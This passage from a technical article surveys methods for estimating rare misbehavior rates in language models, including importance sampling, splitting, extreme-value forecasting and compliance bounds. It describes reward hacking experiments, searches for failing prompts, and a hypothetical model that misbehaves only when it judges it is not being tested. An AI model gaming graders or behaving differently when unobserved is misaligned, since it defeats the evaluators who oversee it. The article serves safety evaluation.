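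The sampler extends a population of partial responses, using either the target $P$ or a proposal $Q$ that favors tokens with a high twist. If $\hat\psi$ is the twist, each new token multiplies the response's weight by

$$\frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{Q(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\cdot\frac{\hat\psi(x_{1:t})}{\hat\psi(x_{1:t-1})}.$$

From time to time, the sampler copies or drops responses in proportion to their weights. If the twist is 0.1 for a compliant opening and 0.0001 for a refusal, the compliant opening gets 1,000 times as many copies, and each copy counts for a thousandth as much in the estimate. Over a complete response the intermediate twists cancel, since each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. A bad twist therefore wastes samples, but the estimate stays unbiased with any positive twist, as *Foresight* (2026) notes in applying the method to simulated physical systems. A twist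 of zero could eliminate a route to misbehavior that the target takes.

Liu and colleagues got discouraging results with the method. On Llama-3.1-8B, its estimates were 54% too low for disinformation and 79% too low for hate and harassment. It found no hits for illegal goods, although direct sampling would have found about 13 over the five runs. As with steering, they were testing the method as a competitor to their own, so it may do better if set up more carefully.

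A twist is probably hard to train when there are almost no hits to learn from. One remedy, borrowed from multilevel splitting, is to start with a milder event that happens often and tighten the definition in steps. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, which shares four of Weighted Ensemble's five authors, combined levels with twists earlier in 2026. The main Weighted Ensemble comparisons leave that method out, so they don't show which of the two is better.

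### Openings chosen in advance

An evaluator who has an idea of how misbehavior begins can write the opening instead of waiting for the model to produce it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried this for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. The researchers supplied the first words of reasoning about an exploit, let the model finish the reasoning and the code, and counted how often it cheated.

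If $z$ is an opening of a given length, $P(z)$ is its probability under the model and $r(z)$ is the exploit rate after it, then

$$p = \sum_z P(z)\,r(z).$$

The exploit rate is a sum over every possible opening, so any one opening accounts for only part of it. At the earliest checkpoint in EleutherAI's experiment, five-word openings had an average log-probability of −15.8, or about 1 in 7 million, and 4.1% of the continuations cheated. A typical five-word opening therefore contributes about 6 in a billion. The directly measured exploit rate was 2.9 in 10,000, so it would take about 50,000 such openings to account for it. Longer openings led to cheating more often, but each contributes even less because it is so unlikely. With 100-word openings, 18.6% of the continuations cheated, but the log-probability fell to −145.9.

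To cover more of the sum, the researchers drew openings from a *donor*, a copy of the model fine-tuned on exploits without any reasoning attached. They hoped its openings would lead to exploits while keeping the original model's style of reasoning. They reweighted the successful exploits in the same way as when a steered model writes the first tokens and the target finishes. For comparison, five-word openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about 400,000 times less likely under the model and led to exploits only 0.5% of the time.

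EleutherAI fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on coding problems with known exploits and saved checkpoints during training. The exploit rate rose from almost zero to more than half across the checkpoints. For the early checkpoints, the directly measured rate comes from 64 attempts at each test problem.

| Checkpoint | Weighted estimate | Direct rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.0 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$ |
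| 6 | $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 15 | $5.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 25 | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-2}$ |
| 44 | $1.2 \times 10^{-2}$ | $6.6 \times 10^{-2}$ |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low. The direct rate there comes from two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts, but the small count can't explain an error this large. At checkpoint 100, the estimate is above 1, which is impossible for a probability and shows that the weights were still erratic.

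To find out why, the researchers searched the reasoning behind genuine exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no such word in their reasoning. Most early exploits seem to have been accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that fooled the grader. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of exploits lacked such a word, but the first one typically appeared 41% of the way through the reasoning. The donor's openings had the model planning to cheat from the start, so they missed the way the model usually arrived at exploits.

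Trends in the estimates were more useful than their values. The slope of the estimates over just the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the six exploit types that later became common from ten cases that did not. EleutherAI cautions that this was an easy test, since it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data.

### Rewriting whole responses

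The methods so far work forward from the beginning of a response. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from a complete response and revise it repeatedly. They give each response a numerical score $\phi(x)$ and aim to sample from the *tilted distribution*

$$P_\beta(x) = \frac{e^{\beta\phi(x)}\,P(x)}{Z_\beta},$$

which favors high scores when $\beta$ is positive. The constant $Z_\beta$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because that would require knowing which openings lead to high scores.

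The algorithm builds a *Markov chain*, a sequence of responses in which each depends only on the one before. At each step, it cuts the current response at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It always accepts a new response with a higher score. If the score is lower and the length is the same, it accepts the new response with probability $e^{\beta(\phi_{\text{new}} - \phi_{\text{old}})}$, and otherwise keeps the old one. After enough steps, the chain visits responses in proportion to $P_\beta$.

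An example in Dorman and colleagues' conference slides uses a score for how hard the text is to read. The chain moves from "The sky is blue and cloudy. What day is it?", which scores −3.86, to a version with "blue, radiant and dazzling", which scores 2.26. The next proposal replaces "dazzling" with "cloudy" and scores 0.91. The algorithm accepts it with probability 0.87, which corresponds to $\beta = 0.1$.

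Reweighting is unusually simple here because the token probabilities cancel. The weight is $P(x)/P_\beta(x) = Z_\beta\,e^{-\beta\phi(x)}$, which depends on the response only through its score $\phi(x)$. The constants $Z_\beta$ are unknown except for $Z_0 = 1$. The researchers run chains at gradually increasing values of $\beta$, add 200,000 direct samples, and solve for all the constants together using the overlap between neighboring distributions.

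Dorman and colleagues tested this on an 8-million-parameter story model, with reading difficulty as one score and the response's log-probability as another. For each score, the chains used about 400 million tokens, as did a direct sample of about 4 million responses. The chains reached more extreme scores than any in the direct sample, and in the slides the researchers claim a 100-million-fold improvement over direct sampling. A gain that large must refer to the far tail, where there are no direct counts to check the estimates against. They did compare their final estimates with those from chains half as long. In the tail, some estimates changed by almost as much as their own value, and the researchers conclude only that the tail estimates are likely to be of the right order of magnitude.

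Although the score was supposed to measure difficult prose, many of the extreme responses consisted of a few syllables repeated over and over, such as a name ending in dozens of "ru"s, to which the model still gave a fairly high probability. An evaluator who optimizes a score this hard has to read the responses to see what kind of text it favors.

### Misbehavior that comes without warning

All these methods depend on some sign that a response is getting closer to misbehavior. Suppose the rate is again 1 in 10,000 over four stages, but half of the responses pass each of the first three stages and only 1 in 1,250 passes the last. With 1,000 partial responses per stage, the relative error is now 112% instead of 19%. Direct sampling would reach the same error with about 8,000 responses, so most of the advantage over direct sampling is lost.

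In the extreme case, an agent works normally for 500 tokens and then issues a delete command with probability one in a million, whatever it wrote before. Every partial response has the same $\psi$, so no signal can identify the more promising ones. Weighted Ensemble then does slightly worse than direct sampling, because its final responses have unequal shares. Tilting doesn't help either if the score is 1 for misbehavior and 0 otherwise. Until the chain finds its first hit, every new ending scores the same as the old one, so the algorithm accepts them all and is in effect sampling directly. Dorman and colleagues recommend replacing such a score with one that varies smoothly and correlates with the behavior, perhaps from a reward model (a model trained to score responses).

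A partial response may contain signs of later misbehavior that aren't visible in its text. On the toxic story prompt, the judge's score was a poor guide on its own, but activations from the same model made the method better than direct sampling. This result is encouraging for behavior that is determined inside the model before it appears in the text. The accidental exploits in EleutherAI's experiment are a harder case because there may have been no plan to detect.

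If misbehavior comes down to a single known token, an evaluator who can see token probabilities doesn't need to wait for the model to choose it. In the delete command example, the evaluator can let the model write ordinary responses up to the point where the command could appear, then average the probability the model gives to the command. The average is one in a million after the first response, and the evaluator needs more responses only to check that the probability doesn't vary between them.

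## Rare failures across many prompts

Sampling many responses to one prompt can reveal unlikely responses to that prompt. It doesn't help find failures that happen reliably, but only on prompts that hardly anyone sends. Suppose a coding agent deletes a user's files if and only if a folder name contains a particular odd string. An evaluator could sample a million responses to an ordinary prompt, at any temperature, without discovering this failure.

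Under greedy decoding, the prompt alone determines whether the model misbehaves, so the misbehavior rate over a distribution $D$ of prompts is the total probability of the prompts that produce misbehavior. Raising the temperature on one prompt shows what other responses the model might have given, but not which other prompts would fail, so the evaluator has to vary the prompts. Importance sampling, splitting and extrapolation all have versions that do this.

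### One-token answers to random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out this problem for language models and proposed the first methods for it. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and simplified the task as far as they could. The model reads a random prompt and greedily picks one token, and the quantity to estimate is the probability that this is a chosen target token $t$:

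$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t].$$

The experiments used eight prompt distributions, each of which draws a prompt's tokens independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another produces Spanish words in random order, and a third produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. The prompts are 21 to 34 tokens long. The models are tiny transformers with one, two and four layers.

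Because the models were small, Wu and Hilton could measure the true rates directly. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts and counted how often each token was the model's most likely next token. They then usually picked 256 target tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and gave each estimation method about 65,000 model calls. In that many direct samples, a token with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 48% chance of appearing at least once, and a token with a rate of 1 in a billion has a chance of about 1 in 15,000.

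Prompts that are extremely rare in testing may become common later, for instance because an attacker looks for them. This risk motivates the work, rather than concern about a model that answers random capital letters with the wrong token. Wu and Hilton also consider a model that looks for clues about whether it is being tested and misbehaves only when it is not. An evaluator who can't write a convincing deployment prompt might still define a distribution broad enough to include such prompts with tiny probability, and estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on prompts drawn from it.

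### Searching for the prompts that fail

Two of their methods apply importance sampling to prompts. They draw prompts from a distribution that favors the target token, then reweight the hits.

*Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling*, or ITGIS, changes the probability of each prompt token separately. If $D_i(v)$ is the original probability of token $v$ at position $i$, the new probability is

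$$Q_i(v) \propto D_i(v)\,e^{s_i(v)/\kappa}.$$

The score $s_i(v)$ estimates how much putting $v$ at position $i$ raises the target token's logit. The method computes it from the logit's gradient, which measures how the logit responds to small changes in the input, and averages over prompts drawn from the new distribution. Because the scores and the distribution depend on each other, the method draws 256 prompts, updates the scores, and repeats this 256 times.

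$\kappa$ controls how strongly the search favors prompt tokens with high scores. Wu and Hilton call it a temperature and write it as $T$, but it is separate from the decoding temperature, and the model still answers greedily. Suppose two tokens are equally likely at some position and one scores 3 higher. The search picks the higher-scoring token 65% of the time with $\kappa = 5$, 95% of the time with $\kappa = 1$, and almost always with $\kappa = 0.2$. Wu and Hilton tested values from 0.2 to 5 on easier target tokens, with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and kept the best value for each model, distribution and method.

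ITGIS can't represent combinations of tokens. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt match, no single token deserves a high score. *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling*, or MHIS, instead scores the whole prompt by the target's logit $M_t(x)$:

$$Q(x) \propto D(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/\kappa}.$$

It samples from this distribution with a Markov chain, as Dorman and colleagues do for responses. At each step it uses the gradient to propose a replacement for one token of the prompt, then accepts or rejects the new prompt. The first third of the steps don't count toward the estimate because they only bring the chain to the right region.

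Any technique for finding prompts that make a model fail can serve as an importance sampler in this way if the evaluator can compute the weights. But both methods give an estimate of zero if they find no failing prompts. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a code designed to be impossible to reverse. No search could find a prompt that produces a particular code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

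### Estimating without a single hit

Their other approach, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD), estimates the rate without finding a failing prompt. For each of about 65,000 ordinary prompts, it records the model's last activation before the logits. It rescales these activations so that their components are uncorrelated, then splits each one into a part $a$ along a chosen direction that favors the target token, and a remainder $b$. Combining every $a$ with every $b$ gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target token.

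The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. In an idealized example with normally distributed parts and a target rate of 1 in a billion, QLD needs around 32,000 samples if both parts contribute equally, and 100,000 if one counts twice as much as the other. If only one part matters, it needs a billion, the same as direct sampling.

The method also assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Suppose the target token appears only when both are unusually high, and each is that high in 1 prompt in 10,000. QLD would estimate a rate of 1 in 100 million. The true rate could be anywhere from zero, if the two never occur together, to 1 in 10,000, if they always do. More samples don't correct this error. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD a far larger budget, its accuracy improved for a while, then leveled off below that of the importance samplers.

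As a simple baseline, they also fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, a method they call *Gaussian Logit Difference*.

### How the methods compared

The next table shows each method's typical error, averaged over the eight distributions. A value of 5 means that estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of five. These factors are converted from the mean squared errors of the logarithms. The constant is the best single guess for all the target tokens in a distribution, and it is about as accurate as direct sampling could be with this budget.

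| Model | Constant | Gaussian | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 13 | 11 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 layers | 14 | 12 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 4 layers | 14 | 12 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Averaged over prompt distributions, searching for failing prompts gave more accurate estimates than extrapolating from ordinary ones at every model size. ITGIS was the most accurate method on the smallest model and MHIS was the most accurate on the largest, which Wu and Hilton think is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Results varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS did far better than ITGIS on prompts of the form "A for American R for Return", but worse on Spanish words.

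These errors are smaller than an evaluator should expect in practice. Before scoring a method, Wu and Hilton transformed its estimates $x$ into $ax^c + b$, choosing $a$, $b$ and $c$ for each method and distribution to fit the known true rates. They did this mainly because many estimates were zero, which makes their error measure undefined. They held out each token when fitting the transformation used to score it, but an evaluator testing a new model has no such set of known rates to fit.

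This setting is also far from real misbehavior. A developer could block a single dangerous token, as Wu and Hilton point out, but the failures that matter probably involve long responses or sequences of actions. Real prompts also don't consist of independently drawn tokens, and Wu and Hilton suggest using another generative model as the source of prompts.

### A follow-up, and a different way of keeping score

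*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, from July 2026, uses the same eight distributions and three models but changes both the estimation method and how the estimates are scored. Its method, GA-AMLS, is the multilevel splitting of activations mentioned earlier. It raises the difference between the target token's logit and the highest other logit in stages, and the model outputs the target when this difference reaches zero. The random moves between stages follow a probability distribution fitted to ordinary activations.

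That fitted distribution replaces QLD's recombination of parts. It gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution would, which made a large difference in tuning. By default it still assumes the components are independent, but that assumption is now explicit and an evaluator can replace it. An extreme activation found this way may not correspond to any possible prompt.

The scoring problem is easiest to see in the main measure that Wu and Hilton used, the *Itakura–Saito loss*. For a true rate $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, it is

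$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the measure penalizes underestimates almost five times as heavily. It is infinite for an estimate of zero. The follow-up replaces it with

$$\int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t - p}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt,$$

multiplied by $p^{\alpha-2}$ to put rates of different sizes on nearly the same scale. A small positive $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, so there is no need to adjust the estimates using known rates. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two kinds of error. With $\varepsilon = 0$, setting $\alpha = 2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and setting $\alpha = 1.5$ penalizes tenfold errors in either direction equally.

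Which method performs best depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, GA-AMLS beats QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties with it on the two-layer model. At $\alpha = 2$, QLD wins because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS is less biased overall, but its errors vary more from token to token, and it severely underestimates some probabilities on the hexadecimal prompts. The importance samplers often return zero for the rarest tokens, which the earlier calibration had partly hidden.

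Even the true rates are uncertain at the bottom of the range. A token with a rate of 1 in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. That is small compared with the errors of the methods. But even this precision took billions of runs of a four-layer model, so checking estimates this low on a large model the same way is impractical.

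### Forecasting the worst prompt

Anthropic's forecasting method, published in February 2025, applies to larger models and ordinary text. At temperature 1, each prompt has its own probability of eliciting the behavior, even if a single response doesn't show it. An evaluator measures these probabilities for a small set of prompts, estimates how fast the highest ones rise as the set grows, and extends the trend to a much larger set.

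If $p_i$ is the probability for prompt $i$, the method gives the prompt a score $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which rises with $p_i$. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that maxima drawn from many different distributions approach one of three shapes. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Under that assumption, the share of prompts that score above $\psi$ satisfies

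$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

for high enough $\psi$, where $a$ is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which serves as the forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts:

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}.$$

Equivalently, $-\ln p(n)$ is proportional to $n^{1/a}$, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same fraction.

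Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% each have a probability of misbehavior above 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% above 1 in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these thresholds are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a factor of 2/3. The forecast applies the same factor again for each further tenfold narrowing of the top group.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Forecast for the worst prompt |
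|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% |

The first two rows are measurements and the rest are forecasts. In these terms, $a$ is −5.68 and $b$ is −19.5. For a model that looked safe on 1,000 prompts, we would expect 100,000 prompts to include one that gets a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

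The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts at the top. If the value at 1,000 prompts had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall by a factor of 50, to 0.03%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but the Anthropic researchers still list it as a limitation.

### How far off the forecasts were

The main tests covered instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and questions about 9 biological hazards. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers measured how likely each prompt was to produce harmful output from four models. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

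Measuring each probability by repeated sampling would have taken far too many responses. Instead, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would give one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. This calculation takes a single pass through the model. It is a weak stand-in for measuring harmful help, because the model could convey the same facts in many other ways. The probability of one sentence is therefore lower than the probability of a useful answer, perhaps by a large factor. The prompts most likely to produce that sentence may also differ from those most likely to produce a useful answer.

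On average, forecasts of the worst prompt were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was off by a factor of about 230. The average may overstate the typical error, because 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. A few must have missed by much more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

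Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a given probability did better. These forecasts used the probability of one key word, given the start of the sentence, and were off by a factor of six or seven on average.

The researchers also ran a smaller test that counted responses containing a key word instead of using a fixed sentence. They drew 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 per prompt where few contained the key word. The forecast for the worst prompt was off by a factor of 1.5 on average. In cases where no test prompt produced the key word more than half the time but some later prompt did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. A smaller error is to be expected here, because key words appear much more often than the fixed sentences. A response can also contain the key word without being useful.

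None of the tests extended a forecast by more than three orders of magnitude. The researchers believe that forecasts for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation on the logarithmic plot. That is true of the distance along the line, but it assumes that no new kind of prompt appears at the larger scale, so the missed-route problem applies to prompts too. Suppose that 1 prompt in 50,000 contains something that makes the model comply every time, and nothing else comes close. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing it, while a deployment with 100,000 has an 86% chance of including it. If both happened, the forecast would still be 1.7% and the line through the ten highest scores might fit well, but the model would comply with the worst prompt every time.

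*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps a forecasting method based on extreme value theory fixed and fine-tunes the model so that the forecasts become more accurate. During training, it repeatedly divides the tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment. The paper also notes a practical advantage of forecasting over importance sampling and splitting, which deliberately cause many failures during the test. Those failures could be dangerous if the agent has access to real systems.

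### Prompts made from templates and from another model

A more limited set of prompts is easier to search. In grade-school math problems made from templates, which vary the details but keep the structure, a small share of the inputs causes most of a model's errors. The cross-entropy method can learn to sample those inputs more often, and has cut the number of model runs needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of up to 156 compared with uniform sampling. Models with nearly the same accuracy on standard tests can have quite different failure rates.

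Eshra and colleagues' method, RareTrap, works on models that an outsider can only send prompts to. It uses a second model's token representations to turn 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, then applies splitting to the numbers. The algorithm runs 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 that produced the most severe behavior, makes small random changes to them to get a new set of 1,000 that produce behavior at least as severe, and repeats.

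The behaviors they studied are very long responses and endless repetition. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the top tenth of responses in successive rounds exceeded 492, then 1,022, then 2,243 tokens. In the last set, 23.3% reached the threshold of 6,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 2.3 in 10,000. It took 3,700 runs, in which direct sampling would have found about one such response. (The two commercial models in the study ran at their providers' default settings instead of greedily, so the prompts weren't the only source of chance.)

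The estimates depend heavily on the model that supplies the prompts. For repetition by Qwen3.8-27B, replacing that model with another from the same family changed the estimated rate from 5% to 0.09%. Every prompt made Phi-4-reasoning write at least 20,000 tokens, which doesn't happen in normal use. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against treating the figures as deployment rates. They compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, and the average estimates agreed well. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates covered by those cases.

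### From rates per prompt to a deployed rate

The deployed rate is the average $p_D$ over the prompts that users send. If prompts fall into kinds, with kind $k$ making up a share $D_k$ of the traffic and having an average misbehavior rate $p_k$, it becomes

$$p_D = \sum_k D_k\,p_k.$$

A very small share can supply nearly all of the total, as in this invented example.

| Kind of prompt | Share of traffic | Misbehavior rate | Contribution |
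|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 99.9% | 1 in 1 billion | $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Dangerous requests, usual wording | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million | $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Dangerous requests, one unusual wording | 1 in 1 million | 5% | $5.0 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| All prompts | | | $5.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The unusual wording accounts for 96% of all misbehavior. A test set of 10,000 prompts drawn from the traffic has a 1% chance of containing it. If the set doesn't contain it, the evaluator would estimate the rate at about 2 in a billion, which is 26 times too low, even after measuring the rate for every prompt in the set perfectly.

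Angell and colleagues found differences this large between wordings when they paraphrased the request about xenophobic attitudes. If users were equally likely to use the original or any of its 25 paraphrases, the worst wording alone would bring Phi-4's average rate to at least 0.7%.

This limits what single-prompt methods can achieve. Yang and colleagues, who hold the prompt fixed, acknowledge that deployment risk may average over prompts. In the example, measuring the overall rate to within 10% by direct sampling takes about 1.9 billion responses. Even if a perfect method gave the exact rate for any prompt in one step, the evaluator would still need about 92 million prompts, because most of the uncertainty comes from whether the sample includes the bad wording.

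Sampling each kind of prompt separately helps far more. An evaluator who suspected the unusual wording could test it directly, find its 5% failure rate with a few thousand responses, and multiply that rate by the wording's share of traffic. Measuring the share requires a large log of real conversations, such as the one Williams and colleagues used, but only involves reading prompts, not generating responses. However, someone has to think of the wording first. The prompt searches described above could suggest candidates, as could the highest-scoring prompts in an Anthropic-style test.

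The overall rate also gives the chance of at least one failure during a deployment. If $N$ prompts arrive with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$ and each gets one response, that chance is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1 - p_i),$$

which is about $1 - e^{-N p_D}$ when the prompts are independent draws from $D$. For 10 million messages in the example, it is 41%. Anthropic calls this the aggregate risk, and its forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The risk can be high even if no single prompt is very likely to cause a failure, because many small probabilities add up.

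This analysis assumes $D$ is fixed, but users who want the misbehavior will change it. If the unusual wording spread online and its share rose from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, the overall rate would rise almost a hundredfold, to about 5 in a million, even though the model hadn't changed. Anthropic's tests drew the small and large sets of prompts from the same source, so they don't measure how accurate a forecast would be after such a shift.

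## Checking an estimate against a permitted rate

Suppose a regulator permits at most 1 hit in 100,000 requests, averaged over the requests that users send. A critic trying to show that a model's misbehavior rate is above this limit has an easier job than a developer trying to show that it is below. A thousand weighted samples can sometimes prove that a model breaks the limit, but proving that it complies nearly always takes hundreds of thousands of direct samples.

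### A lower bound from any weighted estimate

With exact weights, a weighted estimate $\hat p$ is right on average and can never be negative. By *Markov's inequality*, such a quantity can reach 20 times its average at most 5% of the time, because anything more frequent would pull the average up. Hence

$$\Pr[\hat p \ge 20p] \le \tfrac{1}{20},$$

and one twentieth of the estimate is a 95% lower bound on $p$. The bound holds for any proposal and any number of samples. It even survives missed routes and capped weights, since both make the estimate too low on average. It also applies to Weighted Ensemble, whose estimates have the same two properties, but not to self-normalized estimates, which can be too high on average.

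An evaluator who plans several independent runs can use a divisor smaller than 20. The chance that all $m$ estimates are at least $c$ times the true rate is at most $c^{-m}$, so the lowest estimate divided by $20^{1/m}$ is also a 95% lower bound. For five runs, the divisor is 1.8. If the lowest of five estimates is 2 in 100,000, the lower bound is 1.1 in 100,000 and the model breaks the limit. A single estimate of that size would not be enough to show this. But each of the five runs gets only a fifth of the samples, and smaller runs miss the largest weights more often.

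Reporting the highest of several estimates requires a larger divisor, 20 times the number of estimates. Angell and colleagues estimated a 19% rate for Phi-4 on the worst of 25 paraphrases of the question about xenophobic attitudes. Dividing by 500 gives a lower bound of 3.8 in 10,000, so that wording would still break the limit if the limit applied to each wording separately. The worst paraphrase of the request about making someone feel inferior had an estimate of 1.5 in 1,000, and its lower bound of 3 in a million is too low to show a breach.

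### Why no matching upper bound exists

Suppose a model misbehaves in one way at a rate of 4 in a million and in another at 1 in 10,000. A steered version often misbehaves in the first way but shows the second only once in a million responses. In 999 tests out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 steered responses will contain no hit of the second kind, and the estimate will be around 4 in a million, although the true rate is 26 times higher. The estimate is still right on average, because in the remaining test a hit with a weight of 100 adds 0.1 to it.

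Xun and colleagues show that the estimate cannot fall below the true rate by more than a factor of $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the reverse divergence measured on the same samples. This would provide the missing upper bound on the true rate, but calculating $R$ requires the true rate itself. The inequality can therefore be used only to explain an error after the true rate is known.

A cap on the weights gives an upper bound on the rate $p$. If no weight can exceed $W$, the proposal must produce hits at a rate of at least $p/W$, so if $n$ samples contain no hits, $p$ is below about $3W/n$ with 95% confidence. When a tenth of the responses come from the target, $W$ is 10, and showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 3 million samples, or more if steered hits already account for part of the permitted rate. The 300,000 direct samples among them would have given the same bound alone. A cap below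 1 on the weights of hits would require fewer samples than direct sampling, but the evaluator would have to prove that the proposal makes every possible hit more likely, including hits that nobody has seen.

### Three results against the limit

The next table applies these bounds to three possible test results, assuming for now that the judge makes no mistakes.

| Result | 95% lower bound | 95% upper bound | Is the limit met? |
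|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 direct samples, no hits | None above zero | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | Yes, just |
| Weighted estimate of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | None | No |
| Weighted estimate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | None | Undecided |

The direct test passes by the $3/n$ bound if the 300,000 requests are a random sample of what users send. Even a model with half the permitted rate has a 78% chance of producing at least one hit and failing, and a model with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 26% chance. After one hit, the upper bound rises to 1.6 in 100,000, and a test that allows one hit needs about 474,000 samples. The developer has to choose between these tests in advance, because switching from the first to the second after seeing a hit raises the chance of passing a model whose rate is exactly the permitted one from 5% to 7.6%.

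The weighted estimate of 4 in 10,000 shows that the rate is at least twice the limit. Anyone who doubts the weights can check this with 10,000 direct samples. At the permitted rate, only 0.5% of such tests would produce at least two hits, so two hits are enough to show a breach. If the true rate is 4 in 10,000, the test has a 91% chance of producing at least two hits.

An estimate of 4 in a million can't establish on its own that the model is within the permitted rate, but it helps with planning the test. If the estimate is accurate, the model has only a 30% chance of passing the 300,000-sample test. A test of 1.7 million samples that allows up to ten hits is just as strict for a model at the limit, and this model would have a 92% chance of passing it. The larger test would probably also reveal anything important that the estimate missed.

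### What a fitted curve adds

The error bars on a fitted curve cover only the noise in the measured points and assume that the curve has the right shape. Suppose a line through high-temperature measurements predicts a rate of 2 in a million, with a 95% interval from 1 to 4 in a million, entirely below the limit. The lines fitted to Howard and colleagues' refusal data were too low by as much as a factor of six, even over a short extrapolation. The same error here would put the true rate at 12 in a million, above the limit. Markov's inequality doesn't help either, because a fitted value need not be right on average.

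A curve therefore cannot establish compliance or a breach. It can still show where direct samples would be most useful. Comparing it with a weighted estimate can also reveal errors, because the two go wrong for different reasons. If the weighted estimate is 4 in a million and the curve predicts 3 in 10,000, at least one is badly wrong, and 10,000 direct samples would probably show whether the higher figure is right.

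### When false alarms outnumber hits

Judges do make mistakes. If a judge catches a fraction $r$ of real misbehavior and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of harmless responses, it flags responses at a rate of

$$m = r\,p + f(1 - p).$$

If the true rate is 1 in a million and the false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000, $m$ is about 1 in 10,000, and about 99% of the flagged responses are harmless. If the permitted rate is 1 in 100,000, the model's true rate is a tenth of the limit, but $m$ is about ten times the limit.

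The same problem arises in content moderation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model as a judge to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If the judge misses 10% of violations, the measured rate falls by 10%. If its false-positive rate equals the true violation rate, the measured rate roughly doubles. Pinterest therefore tunes the judge's prompt mainly to reduce false positives, while requiring it to catch enough real violations.

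Solving the formula for $p$ gives a standard correction:

$$p = \frac{m - f}{r - f}.$$

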